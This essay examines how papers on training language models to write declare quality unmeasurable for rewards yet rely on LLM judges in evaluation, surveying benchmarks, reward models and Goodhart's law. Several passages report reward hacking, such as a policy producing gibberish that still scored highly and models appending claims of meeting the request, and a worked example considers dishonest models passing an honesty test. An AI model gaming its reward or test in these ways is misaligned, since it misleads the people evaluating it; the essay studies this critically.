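# Qualities called unmeasurable in training but scored by automated judges in evaluation

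## How rewards and judges are used to train and test language models

Training and testing a language model both require a way to tell good output from bad. Researchers can check arithmetic against an answer key and a computer program by running tests. A short story has no such check, so they commonly ask a second language model to judge it. In some papers, researchers explain that nobody can measure a quality such as good writing or sound character well enough to use it as a training reward, so they train the model another way. Yet they then rely on an automated judge to show that the quality improved.

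### Examples, preferences and rules

A language model is first trained to predict text. Developers then make it useful through post-training, which *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (Lambert, 2025) divides into supervised fine-tuning, preference tuning and reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards. *Reverse-Engineered Reasoning for Open-Ended Generation* (Wang, Que and colleagues, 2025) uses a story prompt as an example that can also illustrate all three. In the prompt, a god protests that nobody can speedrun an isekai (a fantasy genre whose heroes find themselves in another world), and the narrator answers, "Watch me."

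In supervised fine-tuning, developers show the model this prompt with a finished story and adjust the model to make each successive word of that story more probable. This gives the model an example to imitate but no information about which of two other stories would be better.

In reinforcement learning, the language model being trained, called the *policy*, writes its own stories. Each story gets a score, called the reward, and the training algorithm shifts the model towards outputs that received higher rewards. Most of the difficulty is in deciding how to score the stories.

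One source of reward is a *reward model*, which developers train to score a language model's outputs. In the classic method, people compare pairs of answers, and developers fit the reward model to their choices. For example, readers might pick the better of two isekai stories and do the same for thousands of other prompts, and the reward model would learn to predict their picks. Developers then train the policy, which is the language model itself, to produce answers that the reward model scores highly. Lambert describes this signal as "at best a proxy objective". A *proxy* is a measurable quantity that stands in for the quality one cares about.

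The other source is a *verifiable reward*, which a rule computes without a learned model of quality by checking whether the answer matches or the tests pass. *What Broke & Why* (2026), a practical guide to this kind of training, recommends such rewards wherever a task allows them, but acknowledges that they mostly can't measure open-ended helpfulness. A program returns the same score every time with almost no computation, and a policy cannot raise its score through flattery. A rule could check that the isekai story runs past 500 words and mentions a god, but a policy could satisfy it with padding that mentions a god. That would be *reward hacking*, which means gaining reward by exploiting flaws in the reward instead of achieving the intended quality. Learned reward models also have such flaws, which are harder to list in advance.

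### How an LLM judge reaches a verdict

An *LLM judge* is a language model prompted or fine-tuned to score or compare outputs, for training or evaluation. *Judging the Judges* (2026) describes LLM judges as the dominant way to evaluate models. In the simplest version, the judge gives a single score. A sample prompt in *The Hitchhiker's Guide to Agentic AI* (2026) tells the judge to reason step by step and then rate a response from 1 to 10 for helpfulness, accuracy and clarity. A pairwise prompt has the judge choose the better of two responses.

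A rubric breaks the question into criteria. Xu, Hirasawa and colleagues (2026), in *Am I More Pointwise or Pairwise?*, attribute the growing interest in rubrics to their use in training models where verification is difficult. They also found a position bias in rubric scoring, in which judges tend to pick score options at particular places in the rubric's list.

Adding up a rubric takes a little arithmetic. *Reward Hacking in Rubric-Based Reinforcement Learning* (2026) gives a typical formula, in which each criterion $k$ has a weight $w_k$, positive for something desirable and negative for a fault. The judge sets $g_k$ to 1 if the criterion holds and to 0 if it does not:

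$$R = \frac{\sum_{w_k>0} w_k\, g_k \;+\; \sum_{w_k<0} |w_k|\,(1-g_k)}{\sum_k |w_k|}$$

Suppose the isekai rubric gives +5 if the narrator really attempts the speedrun, +3 if the ending follows from the plot, and −2 if the story leans on stock phrases. A story that attempts the speedrun but has an ending that doesn't follow from the plot and is full of stock phrases earns 5 out of 10, or 0.5. Cutting the stock phrases raises the score to 0.7. The formula is the same whether that score is reported in a table of results or used in training.

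### From verdicts to a benchmark score

A benchmark is a set of prompts with a procedure for scoring the answers. AlpacaEval, Arena-Hard, WritingBench and HelloBench all rely on LLM judges, but their scores mean different things.

*Length-Controlled AlpacaEval* (Dubois, Galambosi and colleagues, 2024) describes how AlpacaEval scores a model on 805 instructions. The model and a fixed baseline model both answer each instruction, and an automated judge outputs the probability that the tested model's answer is better. The win rate is the average of those probabilities times 100, so a model compared with itself gets 50. The judge favored longer answers. Asking the baseline model for as much detail as possible raised its win rate from 50 to 64.3, and asking it to be concise lowered it to 22.9. Dubois and colleagues therefore fitted a regression that predicts the judge's preference from the identity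 of the model, the difference in length and the difficulty of the instruction. When they set the length term to zero and recomputed the win rate, the baseline model scored 51.6 with the detailed prompt and 41.9 with the concise one.

Li, Chiang and colleagues filtered Arena-Hard's 500 prompts from 200,000 queries on Chatbot Arena, a public site where people vote between the answers of two anonymous models (*From Crowdsourced Data to High-Quality Benchmarks*, 2024). For each prompt, the judge drafts its own answer, then compares the tested model's answer with a baseline's on a five-point scale. It judges each pair twice, with the positions swapped, for a total of 1,000 judgments per model. A Bradley-Terry model, which estimates contestants' strengths from the results of paired contests, converts these judgments into a win rate against the baseline. Papers that use the benchmark may simplify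 this step. *SP^2DPO* (2026), for example, computes a plain win rate and counts each tie as half a win.

Arena-Hard's ranking of models depends partly on which model acts as judge. With GPT-4 Turbo as judge, it ranked 20 models in nearly the same order as Chatbot Arena's voters did, with a rank correlation of 0.93 (1 would mean an identical order). With Claude 3 Opus as judge, the correlation was 0.77.

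*WritingBench* (Wu, Mei and colleagues, 2025) reports an absolute score. It contains 1,239 writing tasks, from legal documents to fiction, each with five criteria written by a language model. A judge scores the response from 1 to 10 on each criterion, and the result is the average. Wu and colleagues also fine-tuned a small judge, which they call a critic, and it agreed with human annotators' preferences 83% of the time. WritingBench scores in the 70s probably come from a later version, which was cut to 1,000 tasks and has a leaderboard that multiplies scores by ten, according to a copy of the project's README on ecosyste.ms.

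*HelloBench* (Que, Duan and colleagues, 2024) tests how well language models write long texts, using 647 tasks. Each type of task has a checklist of four to six questions, and GPT-4o grades how far a response satisfies each one. To weight the questions, Que and colleagues had people fill in the same checklists and give overall scores, then fitted a linear regression to predict the overall scores from the checklist answers. They then rescaled the total so that zero marks a barely acceptable text, which gives a range from −300 to 100. GPT-4o scored about 48 on creative tasks, equivalent to 87 on the original scale of 0 to 100.

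The method's correlation with human ratings was only about 0.32, the highest among the ten automatic methods that Que and colleagues compared. Asking GPT-4o for a plain score out of ten gave a correlation of 0.08. Part of the gap from Arena-Hard's 0.93 arises because Li and colleagues ranked whole models over hundreds of prompts, and averaging hides many mistakes about single texts. Both writing benchmarks are still in use, and *R2-Write* (2026) uses them to test whether long reasoning helps creative writing.

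Win rates and pairwise ratings can also depend on which other models are in the comparison. Epoch AI's *Lech Mazur Writing* page describes a short-story benchmark that replaced grades from 0 to 10 with head-to-head comparisons. A model's rating can now change when other models join the pool, even though its stories have stayed the same.

### One kind of scorer, two literatures

A reward model and a benchmark's judge would each return a number if given the isekai story. *Reward Models Are Metrics in a Trench Coat* (Gehrmann, 2025) argues that they are the same kind of thing, because both take generated text as input, estimate its quality, and aim to match human preferences.

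Some methods are used both to train language models and to test them. Lambert's textbook has a section headed "Generative Reward Modeling (a.k.a. LLM-as-a-judge)", and it describes training ordinary reward models with the Bradley-Terry model, which Arena-Hard uses for its rankings. *Rubrics as Rewards* (Gunjal, Wang and colleagues, 2025) used the kind of rubric found in evaluation benchmarks for training. *Autorubric* (2026) presents a tool for rubric-based evaluation and then uses the tool's scores as the reward in reinforcement learning. The average score on validation prompts rose from 0.756 to 0.795. Scores from a different judge also rose, but that result was inconclusive.

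Wu and colleagues also used their WritingBench critic for both training and evaluation. It selected the better half of a training set of 24,000 examples, then graded the resulting models. It scored a small Qwen model at 7.43 before training, 8.46 after training on the full set and 8.49 after training on the selected half, so selection added 0.03 to the 1.03-point gain from using all the data. Some researchers separate the roles. *A Cheap Verifier is Good Enough* (2026) uses one judge to supply the training rewards and a second, "golden" judge to grade the resulting policy. It warns that agreement with the golden judge does not establish correctness.

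In the 2010s, researchers who applied reinforcement learning to translation and summarisation used evaluation metrics directly as training rewards. These metrics, such as BLEU and ROUGE, count word overlap with a reference text, and the systems learned to produce clumsy text that scored well. Metrics that compared meaning reduced the problem, and for a while researchers could validate a new metric and then try it as a reward. Reinforcement learning from human feedback came from work on game playing and robotics. Gehrmann points out that the 2022 paper on InstructGPT, a forerunner of ChatGPT, cites none of the earlier work on reinforcement learning for text generation.

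To measure how separate the two fields had become, Gehrmann collected up to 300 papers per field per year from 2021 to 2025 and sorted the works they cited by keywords in titles and abstracts, using "metric" for one field and "reward", "reinforcement" or "policy" for the other. Fewer than 10% of all citations went from one field to the other. Reward-model papers cited their own field almost 40% of the time, and metrics papers 15 to 20%. Keyword matching is imprecise, but the gap between these two fields is so wide that I doubt better sorting would close it. The third group, papers on LLM judges, was too small to support conclusions.

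Gehrmann also shows what researchers can miss through this neglect. A paper introducing a reward-model benchmark for translation had concluded that its hard cases called for more sophisticated mechanisms, without testing any translation metrics. Gehrmann tested CometKiwi, a three-year-old metric that is tiny by current standards. It identified the better English-to-Chinese translation 86% of the time, compared with 80% for GPT-4o. From Chinese to English it scored only 59%, compared with 77% for GPT-4o, so the metric was a useful tool that had been overlooked but not a general replacement.

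A paper on training models to write well draws on both literatures, usually in different sections. The method section relies on reinforcement learning research, where the scorer is called a reward model and the usual concern is reward hacking. The results section relies on benchmark papers, where the scorer is called an LLM judge and the usual evidence for it is agreement with human raters. Authors can therefore distrust a scorer in one section and trust a similar one in the other, each time following the customs of the field they are citing. Gehrmann's counts don't prove that this happens in any particular paper, but they help explain why neither authors nor reviewers would notice the inconsistency.

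There can also be a good reason to treat scoring in training differently from scoring in evaluation. Under Goodhart's law, a proxy for a quality tends to stop tracking that quality once someone optimises the proxy. The risk grows with *optimisation pressure*, meaning how strongly developers have trained or selected a model to score well on the proxy. Gehrmann therefore wants the two fields to share methods but use separate scorers.

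### The pattern and the questions it raises

In its simplest form the argument of such a paper runs: no available scorer is good enough to train on, so we trained without one, and a scorer gave the new model higher marks. Wang and colleagues, for instance, cite a lack of "high-quality reward models" and then report gains on the strength of scores from Claude 3.7 and GPT-4o. A reader can put these questions to any paper of the kind:

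- What did the authors decline to measure, and was their reason cost, the unreliability of scorers, or a belief that the quality has no measure at all?
- Does that reason count equally against the judge in the results section?
- Could the judge's preferences have reached the policy anyway, for example through the training data or the choice of which version to publish? Any such route is *leakage*.
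- How much optimisation pressure has the judge's score been under, in this project and in the models it built on?
- Does the score have *construct validity*, that is, does it reflect the quality it is named after, or mostly something else, such as length?
- Did the authors keep a *held-out measure*, one that stayed out of training so that it could check the result? Failing that, is there an *audit test*, a second test of the same quality that nobody had reason to optimise?

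## Establish what the paper refused to measure, and why

Authors who call a quality unmeasurable usually mean that they would not train a model on a certain kind of score, and seldom that the quality cannot be measured at all. Before reading the results, a reader should write down exactly what the authors declined to use (any reward at all, a reward model, a commercial judge, or one particular judge) and why. Recent papers on training models to write give five reasons between them, and a single paper often gives two or three.

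### Five reasons for refusing a score

Most of these papers start from the premise that there is no ground truth, meaning no correct answer to compare an output with. Wang and colleagues, who built the writing model DeepWriter, state that creative writing "lacks a singular, objective ground truth". That rules out a verifiable reward but not a learned one, because readers can agree that one isekai story has a better ending than another even if neither ending is correct. Authors often go from "non-verifiable" to the much stronger claim of "unmeasurable" within a paragraph.

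A different objection is that no judge agrees well enough with people. Wang and colleagues call it "an immense challenge in itself" to train a reward model that approximates subjective quality. They tested no judge themselves, but *Writing-Zero* (Jia, Yang and colleagues, 2025) compared five automatic scorers on pairs of Chinese texts where the preferred one was already known, so guessing would score 50%. Claude 3.5 Sonnet picked the preferred text 53% of the time on cultural and creative writing, and 47% on everyday texts such as messages and social media posts. The best scorer, which had the advantage of training on the team's own preference data, reached 65% and 63%. All five scored between 84% and 95% on RewardBench, a general test of reward models that covers chat, reasoning and safety, so a scorer can evidently do well on a general test and still be close to chance on writing.

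A judge can also agree with people on ordinary texts but fail once a model is trained to score well with it, as Goodhart's law predicts. Jia and colleagues make this objection to reward models that give each text a single number, calling them "prone to reward hacking". They describe models that learned to append long explanations of how perfectly a text met the request, even when it didn't.

Other reasons are cost and the instability of reinforcement learning. In *Triviality Corrected Endogenous Reward*, Wang, Hou and colleagues (2026), a different team from DeepWriter's, accept that commercial models such as GPT-4 provide "high-quality evaluation" but object that using one as a training judge incurs "substantial API costs". Training a custom judge requires many human annotations, and annotators often disagree about writing. This disagreement also bears on the objection about agreement, since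 a judge cannot agree with all readers when they disagree with each other.

Finally, authors may keep a measure out of training because they want to test with it. In *Writing-RL*, Lei, Li and colleagues (2025) train on an LLM judge but avoid the GPT and Claude models that benchmarks commonly use as judges. They explain that if they train on GPT models, "the evaluation will be biased and unreliable". Researchers can make this experimental design choice even if they think highly of the judge.

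### How to tell the reasons apart

Most cases can be sorted by asking what would have to change before a paper's authors would train on a score. If a cheaper judge would satisfy them, they were objecting to cost. If they want a judge that agrees with readers more often, they doubt the judge's accuracy. If they already have such a judge, they may fear that a model would learn to exploit it. If they would train on the score once they had a second test to report, they were reserving the first for evaluation. If no judge could satisfy them, however accurate, they believe that writing has no ground truth and that nothing can stand in for one, a position few authors go on to defend.

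A paper's vocabulary helps somewhat in identifying its reason. "Sample-inefficient", "latency" and "API" suggest a complaint about the resources needed, and "verbose", "over-optimisation" and "hacking" suggest one about exploitation. "Subjective" is ambiguous because it can mean that no correct answer exists or that readers disagree. "Unreliable" is also ambiguous, because an unreliable reward model may be inaccurate on ordinary texts or merely easy to fool. The example or citation that follows usually shows which meaning is intended.

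The same reading works for alignment research. A paper on honesty might say, "No reward captures honesty, so we fine-tuned the model on documents about an honest assistant." That sentence alone gives no reason. If the authors add that raters can't tell when a model is withholding something, their objection is that judges are inaccurate. If they add that a model trained on honesty scores would learn to sound candid, they are worried about exploitation. If they say they wanted to keep their honesty test out of training, they aren't objecting to measurement.

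The abstract often leaves out some of the reasons. Lei and colleagues mention only the lack of ground truths there, and in an appendix on choosing a reward model they explain why they avoided GPT judges. When authors give several reasons, it helps to record each one separately, because the results section may be consistent with one but not another.

### DeepWriter: training on the perplexity of a good text

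Wang and colleagues give three of the five reasons: writing has no ground truth, a reward model for it is very hard to build, and reinforcement learning is "notoriously sample-inefficient and computationally burdensome". They don't argue that a good judge would be exploited or say that they are reserving their judges for evaluation. They also reject distillation, which trains a small model on a stronger model's outputs, as too expensive and limited by the stronger model's ability.

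Their alternative works backwards. They start with a finished text that they take to be good, reconstruct a plan that could have led to it, and then train a model to write the plan followed by the text. The search for a plan needs some score, and they use *perplexity*, which measures how surprising a text is to a language model. In its standard form, for a prompt $x$, a plan $z$ and a finished text $y$ of $T$ tokens (words or pieces of words), it is

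$$\mathrm{PPL}(y \mid x, z) = \exp\!\left(-\frac{1}{T}\sum_{t=1}^{T}\log p(y_t \mid x, z, y_{<t})\right)$$

If the model gives every token of a story a probability of one in ten, the perplexity is 10. If it first reads a helpful plan and the probabilities rise to one in eight, the perplexity falls to 8. Wang and colleagues look for the plan with the lowest value:

$$z^{*} = \arg\min_{z} \mathrm{PPL}(y \mid x, z)$$

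Nobody can try every possible plan, so people improve one plan piece by piece. Suppose $y$ is a popular story written for the isekai prompt.

1. A language model, Qwen2.5-32B-Instruct, reads the prompt and the story and writes out the thinking that might have preceded it.
2. The model takes one segment of this plan and proposes more detailed versions. It sees the prompt, the story and the rest of the plan while doing so.
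3. The search program puts each version into the plan and computes the perplexity of the story. It keeps the version with the lowest value, and since the original segment is also a candidate, perplexity never rises.
4. The program moves on to other segments until perplexity reaches a target or the rounds run out.

A plan that contained the story would make the story very predictable, so the prompts include instructions not to copy it. In one, the model must write "I PROMISE I will NOT copy the solution". The prompts also include instructions to use phrases such as "Hmm" and "Wait" to make the planning less formulaic.

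Perplexity measures how well a plan fits a story. A dull story with a fitting plan would score well, so any information about quality has to come from the choice of texts. Wang and colleagues took stories from the Reddit forum r/WritingPrompts and used readers' upvotes as "an initial quality proxy". They added classics from Project Gutenberg, with suitable prompts generated by GPT-4o, and answers from public datasets. Upvotes are a crude measure of writing quality, but Wang and colleagues refused to score the new texts that their model produced during training.

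The search yielded 20,000 plans for about 16,000 prompts. To preserve the model's general abilities, Wang and colleagues added some 17,000 distilled examples of reasoning from public datasets, mostly on mathematics, code and science. Nearly half of the training set therefore came from distillation, the method they present their work as avoiding, though the writing examples did not. They used the combined set to fine-tune Qwen3-8B-Base, an 8-billion-parameter model that had been trained only to predict text.

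For the evaluation they turned to LLM judges. Claude 3.7 scored WritingBench and LongBench-Write, a test of very long texts, and GPT-4o scored HelloBench. Wang and colleagues acknowledge "the potential for inherent biases" but call LLM judging the most scalable and consistent approach available. These are their main results, with the six WritingBench domains averaged:

| Model | LongBench-Write | HelloBench, open questions | HelloBench, creative | WritingBench |
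|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude 3.7 | 97.8 | 83.9 | 93.2 | 78.7 |
| GPT-4o | 83.1 | 83.7 | 87.6 | 75.7 |
| DeepWriter-8B | 91.3 | 82.6 | 87.5 | 71.8 |
| Claude 3.5 | 89.3 | 82.9 | 88.3 | 60.4 |
| LongWriter-8B | 76.5 | 80.1 | 82.6 | 53.0 |

Claude 3.7 was also one of the models evaluated, and it came first on everything it judged. That alone doesn't prove favouritism, because GPT-4o also ranked Claude 3.7 first on both parts of HelloBench, ahead of GPT-4o. The comparison with Claude 3.5 is more awkward, because DeepWriter beat it by more than 11 points on WritingBench, where Claude 3.7 was the judge, but lost to it narrowly on both parts of HelloBench, where GPT-4o was. The benchmarks contain different tasks, so the judge may not be the cause, but the claim that DeepWriter overtook Claude 3.5 depends heavily on which benchmark is used.

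Wang and colleagues also removed parts of the method one at a time. Without the 20,000 writing examples, the WritingBench average fell by 9 points. When they kept the examples but used the first-draft plans instead of the searched ones, it fell by about 4 points, and LongBench-Write fell by 8. This is the paper's best evidence that choosing plans by perplexity had an effect. Strangely, leaving out phrases such as "Hmm" lowered the score in WritingBench's literature domain by 8.5 points, while leaving out the training data on literature, the arts and ordinary life lowered it by 0.8. Hesitant planning may help a model write better fiction, or it may just lead to fiction that Claude 3.7 scores highly. The experiment can't separate these explanations because Claude 3.7 scored every version.

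The paper contains no human evaluation. Its appendix consists of prompts and graphs of text length, and the section headed "Qualitative Analysis" also relies on scores. These come from a language model that is told it is "an expert judge in AI generated content" and asked to rate five dimensions, including depth of analysis. From these ratings, Wang and colleagues conclude that their method "genuinely enhances underlying reasoning capabilities", beyond superficial fluency.

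Their comparison also lacks an obvious baseline, the ordinary Qwen3-8B, which its developer had already trained to follow instructions. Wang, Hou and colleagues later tested that model and DeepWriter on the same benchmarks with the same judges. DeepWriter scored 85.6 on LongBench-Write, well below the 91.3 reported in its own paper, and plain Qwen3-8B scored 85.2. Plain Qwen3-8B led on HelloBench's open questions, 81.4 to 77.8, while DeepWriter led by just under 3 points on WritingBench. So the method brought a raw model to roughly the same level as the developer's own post-training, with a modest advantage on some kinds of writing. That is a respectable result for a small team's dataset, but much less than a reader of the original table would expect.

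### A reward from the model's own probabilities

Wang, Hou and colleagues wanted to use reinforcement learning without paying for a judge. Researchers in mathematics had done this with *endogenous rewards*, which come from a model's own confidence. The team first fine-tuned a model on good writing to produce a specialist, $\pi_s$. They then trained a copy of it, rewarding each token with $\log \pi_s$, the logarithm of the probability the specialist gave that token given the preceding text.

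This improved most benchmark scores but made the writing more repetitive. The repetition follows from the way the reward is calculated. At any point in a text, the expected reward is an average of fixed numbers, one for each possible next token, weighted by how often the policy picks that token. The average is highest when all the weight is on the largest number, so the best strategy is always to write the most predictable next word. Wang, Hou and colleagues call this tendency *triviality bias*.

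Their correction uses a second model, $\pi_b$, which is the same model before its fine-tuning on good writing. The corrected reward adds a bonus for tokens that the specialist finds likelier than the earlier model did:

$$r_t = \log \pi_s + k\,(1-\pi_s)^{\lambda}\,\log\frac{\pi_s}{\pi_b}$$

The paper sets $k$ to 3 and $\lambda$ to 2. Suppose the specialist gives a safe word a probability of 0.95 and the earlier model gave it 0.90. The factor $(1-\pi_s)^2$ is tiny, so the bonus is close to zero and the reward stays at −0.05. Suppose a rarer word has a probability of 0.20 under the specialist and 0.02 under the earlier model. Confidence alone would give it a reward of −1.61, but the bonus adds 4.42, for a total of 2.81. The rarer word gets a higher reward than the safe one because fine-tuning on good writing made it ten times more likely.

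The main experiment used half of the DeepWriter dataset for fine-tuning and the other half for reinforcement learning prompts. Fine-tuning raised the WritingBench average of Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct from 57.7 to 68.0. Reinforcement learning then raised it to 70.0 with the plain confidence reward and to 71.5 with the corrected reward. Most of the improvement thus came from imitating good texts. The correction added 1.5 points on average and 3.2 in literature, where it helped most.

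The evaluation again relied on Claude 3.7 and GPT-4o, without human raters. To check that their reward picked out good writing, Wang, Hou and colleagues asked Gemini 2.5 Pro, Claude Opus 4 and GPT-4o to mark the best sentences in 10,000 texts. Of the marked sentences, 36% were among those with the highest rewards when the corrected reward was used, compared with 21% for plain confidence. They were therefore using agreement with LLM judges to validate a method meant to avoid LLM judges. This is less inconsistent than it sounds, because their stated objection was mainly to the price of judges.

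### Papers that train on a judge of writing

Other researchers accept that writing has no ground truth and train on a judge anyway. Jia and colleagues trained a judge to compare two texts instead of scoring each text alone. It writes out criteria suited to the request, criticises both texts and gives each a score from 0 to 10. The model being trained writes a group of texts for the same prompt, and the program picks one at random as a reference. Every text the judge scores above the reference gets a reward of +1, and the rest get −1. Jia and colleagues call the resulting model Writing-Zero because they trained it directly from a base model, without examples to imitate.

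For comparison, the team trained the same base model with a conventional reward model that gives each text a single score. The trained model's outputs soon degenerated into largely unreadable gibberish. It still scored 8.87 out of 10 on WritingBench, the highest score in the comparison, while Writing-Zero scored 8.29. The team's own evaluation model, which they built from human annotations of their test prompts, ranked Writing-Zero higher, at 3.84 to 2.83.

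This experiment shows why poor agreement and exploitation are separate objections. The conventional reward model was more accurate than the comparing judge at predicting which creative text was preferred (65% against 57.5%), but training with it produced the worse writer. Accuracy on a fixed set of texts was a poor guide to how well the scorer would hold up in training. Jia and colleagues also changed the training algorithm between the two runs, so pairwise comparison may not explain the whole difference.

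Human evaluators rated Writing-R1, which went through the same training as Writing-Zero but started from a model that had already learned from examples. The evidence for Writing-Zero's own improvement comes from automated scores. On 166 prompts, evaluators rated Writing-R1 better than its starting point 47 times, worse 13 times and equal 106 times. That lead is very unlikely to be luck. Against a version trained with the conventional reward model, they rated Writing-R1 better 28 times, worse 18 times and equal 120 times. A split at least that uneven would arise by chance nearly one time in five, so the human ratings only weakly support the claim that comparing texts works better than scoring them one at a time.

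Lei and colleagues provide figures on two of the objections, agreement and cost. They had five annotators choose the better text in each of 300 pairs and took the majority verdict. Claude 3.7 Sonnet agreed with the majority 82% of the time, Qwen-Plus 75% and GPT-4o 70%. These rates are far above those Jia and colleagues found. Whether judges can measure "writing" depends a good deal on what readers are asked to look for, and the annotators' instructions may explain part of the gap. Lei and colleagues told them to focus on correct content and proper use of source materials, which are easier to agree on than style.

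They chose Qwen-Plus as the training judge because it was cheap and fast. A training run took 24 hours on eight GPUs and cost about $54 in judge fees, and preparing the data cost about $609 once. GPT-4o cost six to eight times as much per token, so using it would still have kept judge fees to a few hundred dollars per run. At this scale cost looks like a weak objection, though it would become stronger with larger models and longer runs.

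In Lei and colleagues' method, the judge compares each new text with a reference written by another model or by an earlier version of the policy. A win earns 1, a tie 0.5 and a loss 0, and after a win the program substitutes a stronger reference. Judges tend to favour whichever text comes first, so the policy's text always goes second to make winning harder. The WritingBench score of a 7-billion-parameter model rose from 83.7 to 87.2. Annotators who compared outputs on 100 prompts also preferred the newly trained models more often than the strongest fine-tuned competitors. However, training and testing were not fully separate, because WritingBench's critic helped select the training examples and then graded the WritingBench results.

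Liu, Zhang and colleagues (2026) argue in *R²-Write* that aesthetic judgments and cultural preferences are unverifiable, but that an LLM judge can identify repetition, factual errors, wrong citations and departures from the request. They use "verifiable" loosely, since a learned model does the checking. They therefore trained a model to find and fix such faults while it drafts, using DeepSeek-V3.1 as the judge to reward both good final texts and useful revisions. Qwen3-8B's WritingBench score rose from 71.8 to 83.8.

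The division is sensible, but Liu and colleagues didn't keep to it. Their rubrics for general quality include creativity, which seems to belong to the unverifiable half. By their count, 20% of the trained model's helpful revisions on WritingBench corrected facts or logic, 10% brought the text closer to the request, and 70% improved completeness, clarity, coherence or depth. So most of what the model learned to fix varies by degree, and some of it depends on taste.

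All three groups had the judge compare texts. Lei and colleagues and Liu and colleagues both tested this choice and found that training on comparisons produced higher WritingBench scores than training on single grades, by 2.5 points in one case and 5 in the other. The claim that no adequate reward exists for writing may therefore be true of single grades but not of comparisons. The scores can't settle this, since they also come from LLM judges, and WritingBench has rewarded gibberish. The human comparisons are stronger evidence, and they suggest that training on a judge can produce writing that readers prefer, at least when the model starts out competent. So authors who call writing quality unmeasurable need to defend that claim, because it is disputed.

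### The cases side by side

The table lists the two refusals and the three papers that trained on a judge. For those three, the second column gives each paper's narrower refusal. The quality is always writing, though Lei and colleagues emphasize long texts and Jia and colleagues emphasize creative ones.

| Paper | What the authors refused, and why | Training signal | Judge in the evaluation | Human check | Reported gain on WritingBench |
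|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Wang and colleagues (DeepWriter) | Reward models: no ground truth, poor agreement, cost | Good texts, with plans chosen by perplexity | Claude 3.7, GPT-4o | None | 71.8, against 53.0 for LongWriter-8B |
| Wang, Hou and colleagues | External judges: cost, disagreement among annotators | The model's own probabilities, corrected | Claude 3.7, GPT-4o | None | 68.0 to 71.5 |
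| Jia and colleagues | Single-score reward models: exploitation | A judge that compares two texts | WritingBench's judge, own evaluation model | 166 prompts, for Writing-R1 only | 6.89 to 8.29 (out of 10) |
| Lei and colleagues | GPT and Claude as training judges: reserved for testing | Qwen-Plus, comparing with references | WritingBench's critic, other LLM judges | 100 prompts | 83.7 to 87.2 |
| Liu and colleagues | Rule-based rewards: no ground truth | DeepSeek-V3.1, comparing with references and rating revisions | The benchmarks' own judges | Rubrics compared with human judgment | 71.8 to 83.8 |

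A few papers chosen because they fit a pattern can't show how common the pattern is. That would require counting how often it appears in a random sample of papers on open-ended training. The two refusals aren't independent, because the later team used DeepWriter's dataset, benchmarks and judges. All five papers are about writing, so they don't show which reasons researchers give when they train models for character, honesty or empathy.

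The gains in the last column are not comparable across rows. Lei and colleagues used WritingBench's own critic and scored Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct, with no extra training, at 73.2 on the benchmark. Wang, Hou and colleagues used Claude 3.7 and gave the same model an average of 57.7. This 15.5-point difference is larger than most of the improvements in the table.

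## Decide whether the refusal undermines the result

Authors who refuse to use an automated judge's score in training but rely on one in evaluation may be contradicting themselves, or they may be making two compatible claims about different uses of a judge. The answer usually depends on what they meant by "reliable".

### The charge as an argument

Set out in steps, the complaint is:

1. No automated measure of this quality is reliable (the method section).
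2. The evidence that the quality improved is a score from an automated measure (the results section).
3. A score from an unreliable measure is not evidence of improvement.
4. So either the authors had no good reason to refuse such a measure, or they have no evidence.

As Gehrmann argues, reward models and LLM judges serve the same function, so calling them different kinds of thing doesn't resolve the inconsistency.

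If the evidence fails in step 4, the claimed improvement has no support. A mistaken refusal is less damaging, because the improvement may still be real, but the paper then has no reason for avoiding the judge in training and should include a comparison with a model trained on it. Lei and colleagues' low judge fees suggest that this comparison need not be expensive.

The argument works only if "reliable" means the same thing in steps 1 and 3, and often it doesn't. In a method section, it may mean that the judge could still identify good writing after a policy had been trained for thousands of updates to raise the judge's scores, or that the judge could pick the best of eight drafts of the isekai story. Step 3 requires only that the judge usually give a higher average score to the model that writes better. Authors accused of inconsistency can therefore reply that testing puts less pressure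 on a judge than training does, that an evaluation averages over many texts, or that a good measure can be a bad reward.

### Testing puts less pressure on a judge than training

Suppose a team has 100 recipes for training an honest assistant, and 10 of them work. The team also has an honesty test that passes 90% of honest models and 10% of dishonest ones. If the team trains all 100 models and then tests them, 9 honest and 9 dishonest models pass. Half of the models that pass are honest, compared with 10% of the original set.

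Now suppose the team adds the test to the training reward, and that a small change to the weights of any dishonest model would make it pass. Training can then raise the reward without making any more models honest. All 100 models may pass, in which case only 10% of them are honest. The 50% follows from arithmetic, but the 10% depends on a guess about which change training would most easily produce.

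Bayes' rule separates the two things that matter here. Write $G$ for a good model, $T$ for passing the test and $m$ for the training method:

$$\frac{P(G \mid T, m)}{P(\neg G \mid T, m)} = \frac{P(T \mid G, m)}{P(T \mid \neg G, m)} \times \frac{P(G \mid m)}{P(\neg G \mid m)}$$

The last factor is the odds that the method produces a good model, here 1 to 9. The middle factor is the pass rate of good models divided by that of bad models, here 9. Multiplying them gives even odds, or a 50% chance, that a model that passes is good.

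Training on the test pushes the middle factor towards 1, but it may also raise the last factor. Perhaps rewarding honest answers early, before a model can deceive cleverly, builds lasting habits. If that raised the share of honest models from 10% to 60%, the team would do better than in the first scenario even though the test had become worthless. The team would also do better if the middle factor fell only from 9 to 3 while the share of honest models rose to one in three, since 60% of the models that passed would then be honest. Keeping the test out of training also means training between five and six models for each one that passes, since only 18 of the 100 do.

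Training on a proxy can be the right way to get a good model, but it makes the proxy a poor test of whether the model is good. Once every model passes, the test can't show whether the share of honest models rose. Researchers who plan to use a judge's score as evidence therefore have a reason to keep that judge out of training, even if training on it would have worked.

A weak test still provides little evidence when pressure is low. If one recipe in 100 produces an honest model, and honest models are only twice as likely to pass as dishonest ones, about 2% of the models that pass are honest.

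The calculation also assumes that the recipes succeed or fail independently. Most projects try variations on one idea, which are likely to succeed or fail together. In the extreme case, there is a 10% chance that every version is honest and a 90% chance that none is. If the team tests only one version and it passes, the chance that the model is honest is still 50%. But suppose the team tests up to 20 versions and reports the first that passes. If all 20 are dishonest, the chance that at least one passes is $1 - 0.9^{20}$, or 88%, so a reported pass leaves only an 11% chance that the model is honest. Readers could detect the problem from the earlier failures, but only if the team reported them.

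Using a different judge for testing may not be enough to keep the pressure low. In *Examining Reasoning LLMs-as-Judges in Non-Verifiable LLM Post-Training*, Liu, Yu and colleagues (2026) treated gpt-oss-120b as a "gold-standard" judge. They trained smaller judges to imitate its scores, then used those judges to reward an 8-billion-parameter Llama model. When the smaller judges scored without reasoning first, the Llama model showed ordinary reward hacking, in which its scores from the training judge rose while its scores from the gold-standard judge fell.

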